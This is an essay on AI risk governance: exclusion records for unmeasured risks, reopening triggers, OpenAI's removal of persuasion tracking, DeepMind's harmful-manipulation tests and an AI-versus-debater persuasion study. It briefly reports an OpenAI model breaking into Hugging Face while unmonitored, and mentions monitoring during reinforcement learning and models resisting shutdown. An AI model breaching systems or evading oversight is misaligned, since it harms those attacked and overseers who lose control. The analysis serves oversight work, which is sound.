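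Srivastava suggests giving each claim about a system one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. "Unresolved is not synonymous with safe", and "not applicable" needs a justification that other people can review. Where evidence is missing, the record should give an upper limit on the remaining risk or state that no estimate exists, so that nobody reads a blank as zero risk. Hollek and colleagues similarly let evaluators answer "cannot be determined" when they judge a reply, so they don't have to pass or fail it. The claim that the tutor doesn't cause dependence is unresolved under Srivastava's scheme.

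Srivastava's rules bar full deployment only when an unresolved claim bears on a harm that is severe or irreversible. A rule that treated every unresolved property as dangerous would prevent any release, because every system has countless such properties. Even when the harm is severe or irreversible, a company may deploy within limits if it has evidence that a control stops the harm from reaching people. If the tutor's makers judged dependence to be severe, their safeguard would have to meet that standard. It might not, because pupils could get the full solution by typing a nonsense attempt. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

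### Telling a justified exclusion from a convenient one

A company can fill in every field of a record and still have left a property unmeasured because it feared the result. In *On Benchmarks*, the economist Eva Vivalt describes how this tends to happen when some areas have good benchmarks and others don't. Vivalt is writing about social scientists and offers predictions rather than data, but a company that sells an AI system has at least as strong an incentive to look good. The table applies Vivalt's four predicted responses to the tutor.

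| Response | What the tutor's makers might do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a relevant benchmark | Ignore a university's ready-made unaided quiz | The list of tests they considered omits the quiz or gives no reason for rejecting it |
| Reporting selectively | Try five short quizzes and publish the best result | They have no dated plan saying which quiz would count |
| Defining the task narrowly and claiming broadly | Test "solving set problems" and advertise "better maths results" | The advertisement goes further than the tests |
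| Moving to an area with fewer benchmarks | Sell to adult hobbyists, who sit no exams | The company says no test exists, though one existed in its old market |

Selective reporting gives a harmful tutor several chances to pass by luck, just as repeated attempts at a held-out quiz do. Vivalt recommends that researchers report which benchmarks they considered, which they used, and why they left out the rest, along with every validation exercise that materially affected the final method. Reporting the benchmarks is similar to NIST's advice to list unused metrics, and reporting the validation exercises would reveal the other four quizzes.

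Outsiders can use public documents to check for narrow definitions. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests comparing a model's specification, the developer's account of how the model should behave, with its advertisements, safety framework and evaluation reports to find behaviours the specification leaves out. A school can do the same with the tutor. If the company promises independent learners in its brochure but records that nobody measures independence, it should either run the test or change the brochure.

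Another useful sign that an exclusion is justified is that the company gives something up by making it. The tutor's makers save £150,000 by not running the trial, but they accept a safeguard that may annoy pupils and lower the tutor's ratings, and they give up three attractive advertising claims. A company that left dependence out for convenience would probably save the money, keep the claims and skip the safeguard. The sign isn't conclusive, because some justified exclusions require no sacrifice. For example, leaving the quality of the tutor's chess problems unmeasured doesn't call for a safeguard.

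It also helps to ask whether the company applies its reason consistently. If it calls a term-long study too expensive but has paid for one on whether pupils enjoy the tutor, expense isn't the whole explanation. The record's date matters too, because a reason written after a disappointing pilot deserves more suspicion than one written before it. Both problems are less likely when the approver gains nothing from sales. NIST also recommends that independent assessors, or internal experts who didn't build the system, take part in regular assessments.

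These signs can mislead in both directions. A company may move to adult learners only because they pay more, and a self-serving reason may still be correct. But when the stated reason is cost, a school or charity can test it by offering to pay for the trial. If the company responds with a new reason instead of accepting or negotiating, cost was probably not its real reason.

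## When and how to reopen the decision

The tutor's record on dependence expires on 31 July 2027, and any of three events would reopen it sooner. A fixed date makes someone look at slow changes that nobody thought to watch for, such as pupils using the tutor for more and more of their homework. A reopening trigger is an event, named in advance, that obliges the owner to reconsider the record, so that someone looks at a sudden change within days.

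Suppose something overturns the reason for an exclusion at a random point in the year. With only an annual review, six months pass on average before anyone looks at the decision again. If triggers alert the owner to 70% of such changes within two weeks, the average falls to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 6, or about 2.2 months. Most of the remaining delay comes from changes that nobody foresaw, which only the annual review can catch.

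OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, combines a review schedule with a list of developments relevant to the assessment. OpenAI commits to assessing the document at least every 12 months, and the developments it lists include new laws, changes in model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. In its older *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises more vaguely to review the capabilities it tracks "periodically or when we learn significant new information", so an outsider could hardly ever show that a review was overdue.

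### Triggers that someone can check

A good trigger is tied to something the record relies on, such as its evidence or its reason for not measuring.

| Trigger | What it undermines | Possible wording for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| New reward signal | Evidence about what training favours | The company adds a reward or changes the weight of an existing one |
| New group of users | Evidence from the old users | The company sells to a primary school or directly to parents |
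| A valid test becomes available | The claim that testing is impossible or too expensive | Someone publishes an unaided quiz that predicts exam results |
| Change in the law | The company's freedom not to measure | A regulator asks for evidence of what pupils can do unaided |
| Incident | The estimated chance of harm | A second school reports a fall in unaided results |
| Jump in a related capability | Assumptions about what the system can do | The tutor can solve a whole worksheet from one photograph |

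"Significant new information" is a weak trigger because somebody has to judge what is significant, and that person may prefer not to find out what a measurement would show. A numerical threshold is harder to dispute, but a version can reach it by chance. Suppose the tutor normally gives 60 full solutions on its 200 test questions, and the makers reopen the record whenever a new version gives 74 or more. About 2% of versions that haven't changed in this respect will do so, and a company that ships 20 versions a year has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 80 would nearly eliminate false alarms, but a version whose true average had risen to 70 would reach it less than one time in ten. The makers would do better to keep the lower threshold and respond to the first alarm by simply repeating the count on new questions.

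Developers can easily neglect triggers based on capability because they tend to judge a new model by the last one. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. Staff no longer have to guess whether a model is dangerous enough to monitor, but they still have to measure its capability.

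### Who should decide

Anyone, including teachers and junior engineers, should be able to report that a trigger has fired. The owner then opens a review within a set time, say 14 days, without first deciding whether the report is right. A separate approver reads the evidence and renews, amends or ends the exclusion.

The approver shouldn't be responsible for the product's targets. Suppose the tutor's head of product earns a bonus when average ratings rise. A review may delay the next release or lead to a stricter safeguard that pupils dislike, and it will hardly ever raise the bonus. Even an honest person in that position will tend to ask for stronger evidence than the pupils' interests require. The head of product should give evidence to the review, because they know the tutor better than most people, but somebody else should weigh it.

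OpenAI only partly separates these roles. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Because the leadership is also responsible for products and revenue, the separation depends heavily on how actively the committee uses its powers. Only the advisory group, the executive leadership and five named officers, such as the general counsel, may propose changes to the newer governance framework, so an outside researcher with new evidence would first have to persuade one of them.

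### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion without setting a date or a trigger for reopening the decision. Persuasion was a category in the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023. A model would have reached the "critical" level if it could produce content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. Recent models had reached "medium", the second of four levels, by the time OpenAI dropped the category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

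OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in version 2, in April 2025. Its main reason was that the framework covers only harm that meets its definition of severe, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state laws on labelling AI-generated content. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are.

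As an exclusion record, this includes a reason and some safeguards, but not how persuasive a model would have to become before the reason stopped holding. OpenAI has promised to review its research categories, but persuasion isn't one of them.

This was one of the main complaints of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but said OpenAI is still responsible too, and he cited the old critical threshold against the company's argument. That threshold is the critics' best evidence, because a model that could make almost anyone act against their own interest could surely cause severe harm, for instance by talking power station staff into disabling safety systems.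 OpenAI's reason therefore holds only while its models are well short of that level, which the company can't know without some measurement.

Fortune (2025) reported a more mixed response from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. He was glad that the company had updated the framework but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection matters especially for persuasion, because fine-tuning can make a model much more persuasive.

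### The best case for removing it

The strongest defence is that OpenAI would learn little from a test before release about the harm it wants to prevent. People can use the same persuasive ability to help someone give up smoking or to spread a false rumour about an election. The damage depends on who uses it, on whom and how often. Investigators can look for these things once people are using a model, whereas a laboratory test mostly shows that the model is good at arguing. OpenAI made part of this argument in 2026, when it wrote that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than evaluation before release.

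Withholding one model might also achieve little. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) summarises an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations. Small, widely available models could be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as very large commercial ones, and model size was not the main factor in persuasiveness. If OpenAI had refused to release a model because it was too persuasive, a determined propagandist could have fine-tuned a free one instead.

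This is a good argument against making releases depend on a persuasion score, but a weaker one against measuring persuasion. OpenAI could have measured it in every major model, published the results and let every release go ahead. Researchers would then have had a consistent series from before April 2025 to the present, and the company would have known when its reason was becoming doubtful. Investigations of misuse can't replace such a series, because they count only the campaigns the company catches.

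### Google DeepMind's opposite decision

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a closely related capability, harmful manipulation, to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework is built around critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The level for harmful manipulation covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

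Google DeepMind (2026) then described how it measures harmful manipulation. It records participants' attitudes and randomly assigns each person to one of three conditions: material that doesn't involve AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction. Afterwards it measures their attitudes again and gives them a chance to act on what they now believe. The tests cover efficacy (whether the model changes minds) and propensity (how readily it uses manipulative methods). DeepMind still calls the capability level "exploratory", but it kept harmful manipulation in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026.

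The two companies disagree more about what their frameworks are for than about the evidence. OpenAI's framework sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, while the definition Axios quotes from DeepMind's refers to large changes in belief and behaviour where the stakes are high. New research could therefore matter a great deal under one framework and hardly at all under the other.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

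The most relevant research so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The models came from several companies and included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The researchers assigned them at random to a model, a human persuader, or a control conversation in which a model discussed a neutral topic. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The persuaders could prepare in advance and compete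 for cash prizes, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour.

In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how much less other persuaders moved opinion than the models did.

| Persuader | Points behind the unrestricted models |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, including practice against the AI | 4.1 |
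| Models limited to the debaters' speed and message length | 4.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The models' advantage seems to come largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Slowing the models down reduced the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12 and made the models about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which partners had told them more falsehoods.

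The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, talking to the model raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7p.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, their donations showed no detectable effect from either the model or the canvassers.

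The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation, and few voters would talk to a stranger for that long. A £1 donation is also a small stake. The human persuaders might have done better in person or with people who already trusted them.

### Whether the findings answer OpenAI's reason

The experiments don't affect OpenAI's main reason for removing persuasion in April 2025, which was that it did not meet the threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A temporary change in opinion about UK policy is far less serious than that, and nothing in the experiments suggests how it could lead to harm on that scale. Someone who supported the removal for this reason can still support it.

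The experiments do bear on other parts of the case. OpenAI's framework requires a tracked risk to be "net new", and AI that beats paid professionals while replying instantly comes closer to meeting that requirement than AI that only matches them. The fading is mixed evidence on whether the harm can be undone, because a belief that fades within ten months leaves time for correction, but not before an election held the following week. The participants' inability to spot falsehoods also weakens the argument for leaving the problem to society, because accuracy then depends more on the developers.

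OpenAI should therefore have reopened the decision in response to the findings, although they did not determine its outcome. A written trigger would have made the reopening automatic. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have committed in writing to reconsider if a controlled experiment showed AI beating professional persuaders at changing what people do.

A change in the law had already brought the subject back. The EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks, and OpenAI listed it as a systemic risk in the governance framework it published in May 2026. The framework also sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm, and describes levels of risk, only for the other three risks. It calls its approach to manipulation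 "exploratory due to its nascency", which is an odd reason because OpenAI had rated its models on persuasion until it dropped the category in April 2025. The framework is a public summary, so a fuller version may contain more.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited its models. Constantin attributes the decision to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. Neither concerned persuasion, but together they reopened the whole framework. On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra*. No replacement seems to have appeared by 18 November, when the company published an account of how it manages risk, so outsiders cannot yet tell how the new version will treat persuasion.

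One of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, the Model Spec, has changed. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and human agency, and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. When a safeguard changes, someone should check that it still does what the exclusion depends on, even though this change may well be an improvement.

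Readers can easily miss a removal like this one. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas, 16 months after OpenAI removed it. Anyone who needs to know what a company tracks should read the company's current document, including its list of changes.

### The tutor's record a year later

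In March 2027 a second school tells the tutor's makers that its pupils did worse than expected in a mock exam. This is one of the triggers in the record, so the owner opens a review, even though the school may just have had a weak year.

Two other schools due to start using the tutor in April agree to a small study. The makers choose 72 pupils at random to start at once and another 72 to wait six weeks. Everyone then sits one short quiz without the tutor and another with it. The study costs £9,000. All the figures in this example are invented.

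| Quiz (out of 100) | After six weeks with the tutor | Waiting list | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tutor | 58 | 63 | −5 (−9 to −1) |
| With the tutor | 82 | 79 | +3 (−1 to +7) |

If the makers had tested pupils only with the tutor available, the result would have looked mildly encouraging. The results of the unaided quiz suggest that the tutor does harm, although six weeks in two schools isn't enough to show how large the effect would be over a year. A possible cause is that pupils got around the rule requiring an attempt. The session logs show that pupils had typed nonsense to get past it in 31% of the sessions that ended in a full solution.

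This undermines the calculation behind the original exclusion. A term-long trial seemed worth less than its price of £150,000 because the makers assumed their safeguard would prevent the harm entirely. They now have two options. They can make the tutor check that an attempt is genuine, which would lose 10 points on the earlier scale, but they think there is a 40% chance that this version would still do harm, which would lose another 100. The expected loss is 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 50. Or they can restrict the tutor to hints, which they expect to prevent the harm but lose 35 points in usefulness and sales.

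Without a trial, the makers should choose hints, which have an expected loss of 35 points. A trial that is right 80% of the time would flag the repaired version in 44% of cases, and the makers would then stay with hints. An all-clear would lower the chance of harm to 14%, so they could ship the repaired version at an expected loss of about 24. The average loss with a trial is 0.44 × 35 + 0.56 × 24, or about 29. This is six points lower than without a trial, a saving worth £240,000, so the makers should pay for the trial.

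| Field | Original entry | Amended entry, June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of exclusion | Nobody measures dependence | A university team measures it in the autumn term. The result stays out of training and, as far as possible, out of the choice between versions |
| Ground | A trial costs more than it is worth | Training on the exam would spoil it as evidence |
| Evidence | One teacher's report, the best-of-*n* probe and a guess of 20% | Adds the second school's report, the six-week study and the nonsense attempts |
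| Safeguard | A full solution only after an attempt | Hints only, until the trial reports |
| Claims that may not be made | Three claims about learning and dependence | Adds "Our safeguard prevents dependence" |
| Reopening triggers | Outside funding, a change in rewards, a second school's report | Keeps the change in rewards. Adds any full solution found in a monthly check of 300 sessions |
| Expiry date | 31 July 2027 | 31 March 2028 |

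The makers keep the original entry underneath the new one, with the date, the trigger and the approver's name. OpenAI similarly commits in its governance framework to publishing material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. The makers should also send the results to the schools that already use the tutor, since their pupils may be losing marks too.

### Renewals without new evidence

Suppose instead that no second school had written. On 31 July 2027 the approver receives a note that nothing has changed and extends the record by a year. The same happens in 2028 and 2029. The record's four approvals now all rest on what the makers knew in 2026. The best-of-*n* probe was run on a model the company has since replaced, and nobody has asked whether a trial has become cheaper. A school that sees the latest approval date will assume that somebody checked recently.

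Approvers can easily renew the decision without reviewing it, because signing takes a minute and a real review takes weeks. They may write "nothing has changed" when nobody has checked.

Exceptions to a review rule can have a similar effect. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases often could use that exception repeatedly, although each new model in scope should have its own report.

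The tutor's makers can require every renewal to cite at least one piece of evidence newer than the last approval. This could come from a small check, such as repeating the 200-question probe on the current model, getting a new price for the trial, or asking six schools for their latest unaided results. If the owner brings nothing new, the approver can extend the record only once, for three months instead of twelve. After that the exclusion lapses, and the company ships no new version until someone has gathered new evidence. The expiry date should also fall well before a major release, because an approver who has to decide the week before the school year starts will be under pressure to sign.
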